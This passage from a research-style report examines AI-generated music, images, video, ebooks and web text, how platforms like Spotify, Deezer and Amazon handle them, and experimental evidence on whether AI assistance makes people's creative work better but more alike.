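McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, repeats the 75 million figure a year later, so it may be the old total rather than a new one. McNeal adds that Spotify has removed more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks from its recommendations in the past year. This figure also combines AI music with other spam.

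Spotify originally acted mainly against spam, but it now also restricts AI music that people may enjoy. In 2025 a fake band, the Velvet Sundown, became popular before many listeners learned that its members did not exist (Fortune, 2026). Since August 2026, Spotify has labelled the profiles of such acts "AI Personas" and left their music out of its recommendations (Stereogum, *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations*, 2026). The policy will make demand for AI music harder to measure, because Spotify's listening figures will increasingly reflect its own rules, as Deezer's already do.

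### AI pictures on Facebook

Pictures earn money less directly than songs, since social networks don't normally pay for each view of an image. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some sent visitors to websites full of advertisements. Others tried to sell products that did not exist or to obtain personal details. A third group had no obvious way of making money, though the owner of a page with many followers can sell it or use it for something else later.

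The Facebook pages that posted AI images had a median of 81,000 followers. One AI image was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. DiResta and Goldstein found that Facebook was showing such images to people who did not follow the pages. Comments, including congratulations to AI-generated children on their cakes, suggested that many of these people thought the pictures were real.

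DiResta and Goldstein looked for pages that posted a lot of AI images, so their study shows how these pages operate, but not what share of Facebook's pictures comes from them. In 2023, the researchers identified images partly by visible mistakes such as extra fingers. Generators were much better by 2025, so a similar study would be harder now.

In 2024, 404 Media traced many of these pictures to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines whom Facebook was paying bonuses for popular posts. Many had learned what to make from online tutorials. They were trying to earn a living, and they kept producing whatever got the most reactions. Their pictures included Jesus made out of shrimp, which left American journalists wondering what anyone could be trying to express.

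Since then, Meta, which owns Facebook, has moved to penalise copied posts but has also promoted AI-generated video. In July 2025 it announced that accounts that repeatedly reused other people's posts would lose reach and income, and said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam-like behaviour in the first half of the year. The measures targeted copying and fake engagement, and a newly generated picture does not necessarily involve either. Two months later, Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated video.

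### AI video on YouTube

YouTube channels can earn a share of advertising income, so a popular AI channel can make money for its owner. For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), the video-editing company Kapwing looked at the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that published only AI slop. Those 278 channels had a combined 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers. Kapwing estimated their total income at $117 million a year, though only YouTube knows the real amount.

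Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21%, as AI slop. This measures what YouTube shows new users, but only from one account. A second might have produced a quite different figure, because YouTube chooses each video partly in response to the ones before. Long-standing users probably get less slop if they skip it and more if they watch it. Deciding what counts as slop also takes judgement, and Kapwing, which did the classifying itself, sells AI editing tools.

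Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and they get 1–3% of streams, most of which are fake. On YouTube, which did recommend AI slop, it made up a fifth of what a new user was shown. The comparison suggests that the audience for AI material depends heavily on what platforms promote, so its size is a poor measure of public taste. However, music and short videos differ in many ways, and the YouTube figure covers what users are shown rather than what they choose to watch.

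YouTube changed its rules in July 2025 to make clear that mass-produced or repetitive videos, which it calls "inauthentic" content, could not earn advertising money. In January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos and reported that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's own AI creation tools in December. Most of those channels must have been small, and hardly any can have been among the 278 that Kapwing counted. In October 2026, McNeal noted that YouTube Music had recently begun to label AI songs.

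### Why slop is a poor guide to everyday creativity

People who publish slop choose what to make according to what earns money, so it is a poor test of human imagination, although sceptics sometimes treat it as one.

When AI tracks started to appear on Deezer, head of research Manuel Moussallam and his team wondered whether the tracks belonged to "some kind of new musical scene, like a niche genre", or whether young people were switching to a new kind of music. He told Michigan Public (2025) that neither had happened so far and that much of the material was essentially spam. Because he could examine the uploads directly, his account is evidence against a wider creative change in *published* AI music by mid-2025.

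Deezer also says that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. The 85% figure does not prove this, because it is a share of plays, not of uploaders. If 1,000 hobbyists each uploaded a song that their friends played 15 times, and one fraudster's bots played his songs 85,000 times, fraud would account for 85% of the streams even though 1,000 of the 1,001 uploaders were honest. Deezer may well be right about the purpose of most *tracks*, since one fraudster can upload so many, but it has not published how many people upload them.

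If bulk publishers each uploaded 100 songs a day, 900 of them could supply everything that Deezer receives. By comparison, 5% of Australians told Creative Australia that they had made music or sounds with AI, which comes to about a million people. In a count of uploads, Michael Smith has as much weight as several hundred thousand people who each publish one song, and people who publish nothing aren't counted.

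Very few songs made with the song generator Suno seem to be published. Suno said in November 2025 that nearly 100 million people had made music with it, and Billboard reported that month, citing an investor presentation, that users were making about 7 million songs a day. Deezer was then receiving about 50,000 AI tracks a day, a number that later grew, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. Even if all 50,000 had come from Suno, only about one Suno song in 140 would have reached Deezer, or less than 2% if Deezer's detector had missed half of the AI tracks. The proportion is probably similar on other large streaming services, because distributors usually send music to all of them.

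This fits Mikey Shulman's remark that users seldom take their songs anywhere else, and it is close to Kevin Kelly's guess that nobody else sees 99% of generated images. But most of the 7 million songs are probably rejects rather than songs people keep for themselves, because Suno normally produces two versions for each request and people make many more before they get one they like. Other songs reach an audience through TikTok, a group chat or Suno's own site. The 100 million people also include everyone who tried Suno once and never came back. In early 2026 the company reported about 2 million paying subscribers, who are more likely to be regular users, though some are surely bulk publishers.

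Suno could settle much of this by counting how many songs anyone plays again a week later, and how many are played by only one or two people other than the maker. The second count is probably the best indicator in any company's records of how many songs are made as presents for friends.

Some of these presents end up on streaming services, because a link to Spotify or Deezer is an easy way to send someone a song. PCWPlus reports that since July 2026 Deezer has been deleting fully AI-generated tracks that nobody has played for six months or that fraudsters use. A song that a man made for his brother's wedding could therefore be deleted within a year if the family stopped playing it after that weekend.

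## Books, stories and articles: more titles, and how good they are

About three times as many new ebooks came out on Amazon each month in late 2025 as in 2022, and more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI-written text. Most of these AI books had few readers, but some found an audience, so readers now have more moderately popular new books. We can also learn more from ebooks than from Deezer uploads, because Amazon customers leave ratings, which show roughly how much interest each title attracted.

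### Amazon's new ebooks

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks in 30 categories. The count rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to a peak of more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. They also drew a random sample of 331,360 titles and weighted it to represent all ten million ebooks released from 2020 to 2025.

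The researchers ran the 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through an AI-text detector from the company Pangram. They classed a book as AI unless the detector rated its preview fully human. Hardly any previews mixed human and AI text. Multiplying their yearly book totals by the AI share gives the number of AI books published each year, and the rest count as human.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | AI books (calculated) | Other books (calculated) |
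|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | About 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

As with music on Deezer, the AI titles have added to what people were already publishing. The last column is also a rough check on the detector. If the detector had missed much of the AI text, the number of "other" books should have risen sharply after 2022, and it didn't.

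Much of the boom has little to do with self-expression, because someone who has a chatbot write a travel guide is usually trying to sell information. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books grew ninefold, sports books nearly sevenfold and self-help fivefold. Romance tripled, but the general category of literature and fiction grew by only 30%.

As with songs, the number of titles is a poor guide to how many people are taking part. In an earlier version of the study, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel ranked authors in eight narrow genres by output. The tenth most prolific published about 20 books a year before AI and more than 100 in 2025. One author's 456 titles had received a total of 37 ratings.

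### How the study measures a book's value

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted customer ratings instead. They tested this measure on older data that included estimated sales. The correlation between ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months (1 would be a perfect match). Ratings are therefore good enough for comparing large groups of books, but not for judging a single title.

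Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To correct for this, the economists counted every book's ratings in February and April 2026, estimated how fast ratings build up at each age, and projected each book's total six years after release. For example, if books typically have a quarter of their six-year total after one year, a one-year-old book with 10 ratings counts as having 40. For books from late 2025, this is a long projection from very little data. But AI books also did worse on Amazon's sales ranking, which doesn't depend on ratings.

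The economists use "quality" to mean whatever leads people to buy a book. A predictable thriller can score far higher than an original poetry collection, so the results are weak evidence about whether writing has become deeper. In the latest revision, they replaced "quality" in the title, which is now *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*.

The average number of ratings per new book fell after 2022, but AI may not be the cause, since people might have been reading or rating less. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore compared categories. A general decline in reading should affect travel and education books alike, but releases grew much more in travel. Ratings per book fell further in the faster-growing categories, by about 6% when releases rose by 10%. Something else, such as a fashion for get-rich-quick publishing courses, could still have attracted many weak books to the same categories,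 but the detector helps to rule that out.

### What happened to average books, the best books and established authors

AI books get about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and they score about 0.2 stars lower. Ratings for the other books held steady, so the growing number of AI books explains the fall in the average.

Most of the gap reflects who uses AI. More than 40% of books by authors who had published nothing before 2023 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used AI more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books received about 35% fewer ratings than the non-AI books in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025. So the typical author who tried AI did not write more popular books with it, although some may have used AI for quick side projects and saved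 their best ideas for books they wrote themselves.

The top 200 new books in each category and month were about as popular as before AI. Further down the ranking, books were more popular than those previously in the same positions. The 700th-ranked new romance of the month, say, now attracts more readers than its counterpart did in 2021. This happens because some of the additional books are decent and push weaker ones down the list.

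Established authors whose first book came out between 2010 and 2022 published at a steady rate until mid-2023 and published more from 2024, after allowing for the stage of their careers. In the latest revision of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found that these writers' output of books without AI text stayed stable, so the increase came from books with AI text.

The economists used a standard model of how people choose between products to estimate how much readers gained from AI books. For each year, they compared consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, with and without those books. The estimated gain was 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3% to 10% under other assumptions about how readily readers substitute one book for another.

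The 7% gain is small compared with the tripling of output, and it is less certain than the other results. In January 2026 the same economists had estimated the eventual gain at between a quarter and a half. Their model also always produces some gain, because it assumes that an additional book can only add to a reader's options. It leaves out the time people spend sorting through bad books, so it can't show whether AI titles are making good ones harder to find.

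### Whether more titles bury good work

People who worry that good books will get buried point to the falling average, while optimists point to the growing number of decent books. Both can be right. Suppose 1,000 books come out in a year, and readers would score them as shown in the first column. The next year AI adds 2,000 more, 40 of them good and the rest bad.

| | Without AI books | With AI books |
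|---|---|---|
| Excellent books (9 out of 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Good books (7 out of 10) | 90 | 130 |
| Mediocre books (4 out of 10) | 900 | 900 |
| Bad books (2 out of 10) | 0 | 1,960 |
| Average score | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Share that are good or excellent | 10% | 4.7% |

The average falls by a third, but readers have 140 books worth reading instead of 100. The ten best books are the same, while the book ranked 120th is now a 7 instead of a 4. Reimers and Waldfogel found the same pattern on Amazon.

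Whether readers are better off depends on how they choose books. Those who buy what friends recommend gain the 40 good books and never encounter the 1,960 bad ones, but those who pick at random now have to try about 21 books to find a good one, up from 10. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books?* (2026) concludes that society gains modestly, provided people can easily ignore the weak books. According to an earlier version of the estimates, in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), readers would have lost 13% of their surplus if books had become worse on average without becoming more numerous. The larger number of books turned that loss into a gain of about 5%.

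Having more good books can help readers but hurt writers, because each book may sell fewer copies. In the example, the number of good and excellent books rises from 100 in the first year to 140 in the second. If readers buy 14,000 copies of these books each year, average sales fall from 140 copies per book to 100.

For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through an AI detector and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. Novels the detector flagged as more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11% of the revenue in the first three months after release. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026.

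In six of eight genres, books released in 2025 earned less in their first three months than books released in 2023. Among novels with no AI text, earnings fell in seven of the eight. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and earnings rose by 35%.

That is consistent with AI novels taking sales from human ones, but eight genres is a small sample, and romance or crime could have lost readers for other reasons. The study's most dramatic figure, a 19-fold increase in the number of titles selling in a quarter, is partly a result of which books were sampled. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so hardly any were on sale at the start.

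Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books received as many ratings as before, which seems to conflict with falling revenue. But they covered every kind of ebook, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at self-published genre fiction, where AI books compete most directly. Ratings could also hold steady while revenue falls if writers cut their prices to match cheap AI titles. And a steady average could hide losses among beginners, because a first novel with no ratings looks much like the AI books around it, while an established novelist already has a following. If good work is going unnoticed, it is probably by unknown writers, who are also the writers in this market most like hobbyists.

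Chakrabarty and colleagues report that, among the best-selling novels, those with substantial AI text contained more expressions that appear in only a handful of existing books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Commercial success with AI may therefore come partly from other writers' distinctive phrases.

### Clarkesworld and Amazon's limits

Magazine editors have to open every story they receive, whereas readers can leave the sorting to other customers. Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, pays 12 cents a word and at the start of 2023 took submissions all year round. Its editor, Neil Clarke, was used to receiving about ten stories a month that reworked other people's published fiction. He banned about 120 submitters in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February, according to Newser's *Sci-Fi Publisher Overwhelmed With AI Submissions*. He then closed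 submissions, and three days later he gave an interview, published in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023).

AI made an existing spam problem much worse. Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, wrote that spam submissions had been increasing since the early days of the pandemic. By mid-February, 38% of the month's submissions had led to bans. As with AI music, the motive was money. Other editors told Clarke that the surge mainly hit well-paying magazines that never closed to submissions, because "write for money" schemes promote those magazines (quoted in Willison, *A Concerning Trend*).

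The magazine later reopened. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counts 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, about 130 a month more than in 2024. The total excludes the AI stories that led to bans but includes stories he suspected, without being sure, of involving AI. Those suspected stories also rose by about 130 a month, so the number that raised no suspicion held steady. At this one magazine, AI seems neither to have discouraged people from writing their own stories nor to have inspired more people to try.

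Amazon has no editors to screen self-published books, but it limits how many an author can publish. The Guardian reported on 20 September 2023 that the limit would be three a day, or 1,095 a year (cited by Reimers and Waldfogel). The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives the maximum as ten a week, so Amazon may have roughly halved the limit since. The Initiative also describes a man who tries to reach that maximum and has 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach either limit, and the number of new ebooks still grew by three quarters between 2023 and 2025.

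Amazon requires authors to tell the company if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's May 2026 paper. Text that AI drafted counts as AI-generated even if the author then rewrote much of it. Authors who only had AI assist them don't have to declare it. Amazon doesn't pass the information on to shoppers, and none of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. Shoppers who want to avoid AI books therefore have to guess from the preview.

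### AI text on the web

Web publishers face no editor or upload limit. The best-known estimate of AI's share of web articles comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Articles written mainly by AI made up 36% of those published a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% of those published two years after. The share has stayed at about 50% since early 2025.

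Detectors work in two main ways. Some, including Pangram's, learn from many labelled examples which patterns of wording distinguish AI text from human text. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable. Graphite used three commercial detectors and averaged the results. It tested them on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% as AI. It also had three AI models write 2,000 articles each. On average the detectors missed 2% or less of these, though one missed 4.9% of the articles by Gemini. Graphite's first study, in October 2025, relied on a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

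Errors this small would change a result of 50% by less than a percentage point. But Graphite tested the detectors only on articles that AI had written from start to finish, so it doesn't know how well they handle an AI draft that a person has reworked. Many people may use AI this way.

A low error rate is also less reassuring when someone uses a detector to judge one person. If Clarkesworld ran 1,000 human-written stories through a detector with a 1.8% false-positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 18 of them. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of the text as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

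Academic researchers have since measured the whole web, including old pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages and corrected for detector errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau, which concerns only *new* articles. The overall share keeps rising as new pages, half of them AI-written, join the older ones.

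Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports a lower estimate, with signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten pages from July 2026. The gap is larger than it looks, because Pew sampled only English-language pages, and Visokay and colleagues put the share among those at 33%. Differences in method explain at least part of it. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, stripped out menus and other standard elements, and adjusted for AI text that detectors miss. The methodology of Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* describes no adjustment for missed AI text. Pew found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

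Readers probably see less AI text than these shares suggest. In Graphite's earlier research, people wrote 86% of the top Google results and 82% of the pages chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. But search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so comparing them with new articles overstates how much search engines avoid AI text. Graphite suspects AI articles get less traffic but has not measured it.

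AI text is also most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 28% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 12% in the most connected. The least connected sites belong to small businesses, local clubs and private individuals, and the researchers' examples from the bottom two groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Some of the AI text there may come from people who wanted help putting their own ideas into words, and some from marketing, but the researchers didn't separate the two.

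### People who write for pleasure

A book for sale or a company's web page is at best a borderline case of everyday creativity, and most people who write with AI never publish the result commercially. Ten percent of Australians told Creative Australia that they had used AI for stories, poems or other creative writing in a year. That is about two million people, more than the 1.6 million AI ebooks that authors worldwide released on Amazon in 2025.

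Chakrabarty and colleagues point to the Reddit forum WritingWithAI as one place where these writers share methods for turning a one-line premise into a finished novel. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, cite an August 2025 post there whose title begins "I enjoy neither writing nor reading", but whose author claims to be extremely addicted to AI story generators. Enthusiasts could welcome this person as a newcomer to storytelling, while Ge Wang would probably see a consumer with a new product. As with role play, which description fits better depends on how much of each story the person invents. We also can't tell from one post how many people are like its author.

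Established amateur and professional writers are divided over using AI. In an April 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% of 1,229 authors, most of them exclusively self-published, used AI to help with their work. Another 48% neither used it nor planned to, and more than three quarters of non-users thought it was unethical.

Fan fiction would provide a better test than Amazon of whether lack of skill had kept many people from writing. Fans write these stories about existing characters and usually post them for free, so bulk publishers have little reason to take part. If lack of skill had been the obstacle, then since 2022 the number of people posting a first story should have risen above its earlier trend, and a fair share of these newcomers should have posted again. Writers may hide their use of AI from readers who dislike it, so researchers would also need to run an AI detector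 on the stories.

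## Experiments on whether AI makes individuals more creative

Less successful authors use AI more than successful ones do, so differences between books written with and without it partly reflect differences between the writers. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets to use AI. In most of these experiments, judges rate people's work slightly higher when AI has helped, but the works also become more alike. The higher ratings largely disappear once people work without AI again.

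### How researchers score creativity

Researchers usually call a piece of work creative if it is both novel and useful. They ask judges to rate the two qualities separately, ideally without telling them which pieces AI helped with. What counts as useful depends on the task. For an advertisement it can mean how well it would perform on social media, and for a story it can mean whether a publisher might want it. Neither definition fits a bedtime story written for one child, because both reward work that strangers would like.

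Many experiments use short tests instead of finished works:

- The alternate uses task asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick. Researchers count the ideas (fluency), count how many different categories they fall into (flexibility) and rate how unusual they are (originality).
- The divergent association task asks for ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning. "Apple", "justice" and "galaxy" would score higher than "apple", "pear" and "plum".
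- The remote associates test gives three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("book").

The first two test divergent thinking, which means coming up with many varied ideas. The third tests convergent thinking, which means finding the one answer that fits. All three are quick and easy to score, but someone who can think of thirty uses for a brick won't necessarily write a good story.

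Judges can rate stories one at a time, but they can't easily say how alike 300 stories are. Researchers measure this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a model assigns to a text or picture so that items with similar content get similar lists. The most common way to compare two lists, A and B, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

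The top half multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For two-number lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A group of works is more diverse when the average similarity between its works is lower.

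Embeddings mainly reflect subject and wording, so two poems about a grandmother's funeral may be rated very similar even if each contains details that mean a great deal only to the writer's own family.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in the UK write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Each story was about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet, assigned at random. Ninety-five people wrote without help, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Writers couldn't paste the ideas into their stories. Nearly nine in ten of those offered ideas asked for at least one, and those allowed up to five took 2.55 on average.

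A separate group of 600 people then rated six stories each on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. The novelty score averages their ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score averages their ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how easily it could become a book and how likely a publisher would be to develop it.

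| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, writers with low word-test scores | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, writers with low word-test scores | +5.5% | +11.5% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

These percentages represent small changes on the 9-point scale. Unaided stories averaged about 3.8 for novelty, and access to five AI ideas added 0.3 points. Readers also found the stories written with five ideas better written and more enjoyable, but no funnier. Writers rated their own stories about the same with and without AI.

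Before writing, everyone took the divergent association task. High scorers wrote equally good stories with or without AI. Low scorers gained the most, and with five AI ideas their stories were as good as those of high scorers, up to 26.6% better written and 22.6% more enjoyable than without AI. This is some of the best evidence for the view that AI helps people who lack skill. But the task measures how well people can think of unrelated words, and someone can do that well and still write dull stories.

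The rating scale can't explain why the high scorers didn't improve, since average ratings were far below the maximum of 9. GPT-4's ideas were probably no better than the ones the high scorers would have come up with themselves. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI made the best stories better than what the most creative people could write alone.

Starting from GPT-4's premise may not make a weak writer any better at inventing premises, and readers seem to have taken this into account. When they learned which writers had received AI ideas, they reduced those writers' claim to ownership by at least a quarter, although most still considered writing such a story a creative act.

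Access to AI raised similarity by about a tenth of the 8.1 points that the unaided stories' scores spanned. That span is a better comparison than the full scale of 0 to 100, because eight-sentence adventures in three settings are bound to resemble one another. Doshi and Hauser also found that stories by people offered AI were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were, so writers seem to have stayed near the idea they received. The software sent GPT-4 an identical request every time for each story subject, so many of the writers were in effect getting their premises from the same source.

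This kind of homogenisation matters less for everyday creativity than for publishing. If two parents who have never met tell their children similar pirate stories, neither family loses anything, but someone who reads hundreds of new stories a year would notice the sameness.

### What 28 studies show together

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. Twelve of the studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't. To put different tests on one scale, it used an effect size called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. For example, if story ratings typically vary by 1.5 points around their average, a g of 1 would mean a difference of 1.5 points between the groups' averages.

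For the creativity of individual work, the effect size (g) was 0.27 in favour of AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 61% of people without it (no effect would be 50%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so the true average effect could range from almost nothing to a moderate improvement. The interval includes zero if any one of certain results is left out.

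Gains also varied widely around the average. Laypeople gained 0.65, while academic participants, who include students, and business professionals showed no measurable gain. The gain was 0.74 for inventing products and only 0.05 for creative writing. GPT-3.5 was associated with larger gains than the more capable GPT-4.

All seven results for laypeople in Holzner and colleagues' list of studies come from two papers. Both used versions of GPT-3.5 and asked people to come up with ideas, including ideas for products. The gain could be due to the people, the task or the model, and these data can't separate the three, so they don't establish that AI helps ordinary people most.

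Creative writing is the task closest to everyday expression, and AI's average effect on it is near zero. The interval, from −0.41 to 0.51, includes both Doshi and Hauser's improvement and a moderate loss. The way people share the work with AI may explain some of the variation. In a randomised trial with 112 students, taking turns with AI led to less creative stories (*Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students*).

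*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) found that AI improved performance in creative writing but made the experience of writing worse. That may be worth it for a professional on a deadline, but many hobbyists write for the experience.

Holzner and colleagues found that AI assistance reduced diversity, with a g of −0.86. This means the typical AI-assisted work was less distinctive than roughly 80% of unaided works. The interval, from −1.33 to −0.40, is well below zero, but the estimate rests on only six results from four studies, and two of the six results are Doshi and Hauser's. Without the most extreme result, the effect shrinks to −0.66. The evidence that AI made these texts more alike is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and none of the six results concerns pictures or music.

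The loss of diversity is three times as large as the gain in creativity, but that doesn't make AI harmful on balance. The first figure measures how much the works differ, and the second measures how good each one is. How much diversity is worth giving up for better works depends on who the works are for.

### Why the works become more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which language models scored as high as people or higher on standard creativity tests but gave substantially less diverse answers. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much diversity to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

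Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) reports that a broad set of models responded to creative prompts more similarly than people did, so using different chatbots would do less to avoid the problem than one might expect.

How alike people's stories become also depends on how much of the work they hand over to AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote a story alone on the first day and with AI on the second, dividing the work in one of several ways. The stories' similarity in genre rose from 0.53 to about 0.59 when people only confirmed what AI had produced, but did not rise measurably when they still took part in finding the idea and planning the story.

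In the same experiment, the more of the creative work AI did, the less the stories drew on the writers' own experience and the more they followed popular genres. This finding matters more for personal expression, because a woman who sets out to write about her first job and ends up with a detective story has lost something, even if readers prefer the detective story.

Other experiments suggest that homogenisation is avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using story plots from ten AI personas instead of one standard request. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way. This is more encouraging for people who design the tools than for current users, most of whom probably don't ask a chatbot to take on several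 personas.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), groups of people, groups of AI models and mixed groups created stories over many rounds. The AI-only groups' stories were the most diverse at first but became less so. The mixed groups' stories started about as diverse as the human groups' stories and ended up the most diverse. Results from a single round would therefore have been misleading. However, being in a group with AI models is different from writing with a chatbot's help.

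Four studies by a team that includes Doshi and Hauser found that AI-assisted work was individually better but less diverse in story writing, caption contests and other tasks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*. The pattern is therefore not limited to eight-sentence adventure stories, though one of the four studies is the experiment with GPT-4's story ideas.

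### What remains when the tool is gone

Experiments that take the AI tool away have found little sign that people then do better on their own, as they should if AI had deepened their creativity by teaching them something. The evidence is mixed on whether they do worse, as they should if Ge Wang is right that unused abilities wither.

The longest creative experiment of this kind lasted a week, with a follow-up on day 30. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 61 students into two groups. Every day, each student spent up to three minutes on the alternate uses task and then solved a practical problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Thirty students always worked alone. The other 31 used ChatGPT with GPT-4 on days 2 to 6 and worked alone on days 1 and 7. At the follow-up, everyone listed uses for a sponge without help.

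On day 6, the ChatGPT group scored 39.8 for novelty in the alternate uses task, compared with 14.8 for the other students. The next day, without ChatGPT, it scored 17.6 against 13.0, a gap that could be due to chance. Even the large gap on day 6 needs careful interpretation, because Liu and colleagues added up the scores of all a student's ideas. A student who takes a long list from ChatGPT gets a high total even if each idea is ordinary.

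Liu and colleagues write that no significant differences in creative performance remained after students lost access to ChatGPT, but their detailed results show two, both in favour of the former ChatGPT users. These students' solutions to the practical problem were more useful on day 7, and their ideas for the sponge were more novel on day 30. With eleven such comparisons, one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance. Either way, the students' unaided performance did not get worse.

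The similarity of their ideas is more worrying. On day 1 it was about the same in both groups (0.35 and 0.36), but by day 30 it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. The former users may have picked up a style of answer from ChatGPT and kept using it. However, the day-30 result comes from a single object and two groups of about 30 people. Because the researchers compared each student's ideas with everyone else's, a few students with similar ideas can noticeably raise a group's average.

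The study went viral with a much stronger message. Baskan's *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* describes a claim that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months might have suffered permanent damage. The experiment can't support that claim, because the students used ChatGPT for five days and performed normally afterwards.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested far more people (1,100), but for only ten to twelve minutes each. In the first of two experiments, 460 people did the alternate uses task for three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and some got no help. Then everyone played the computer game Snake for a minute and did the task once more without help.

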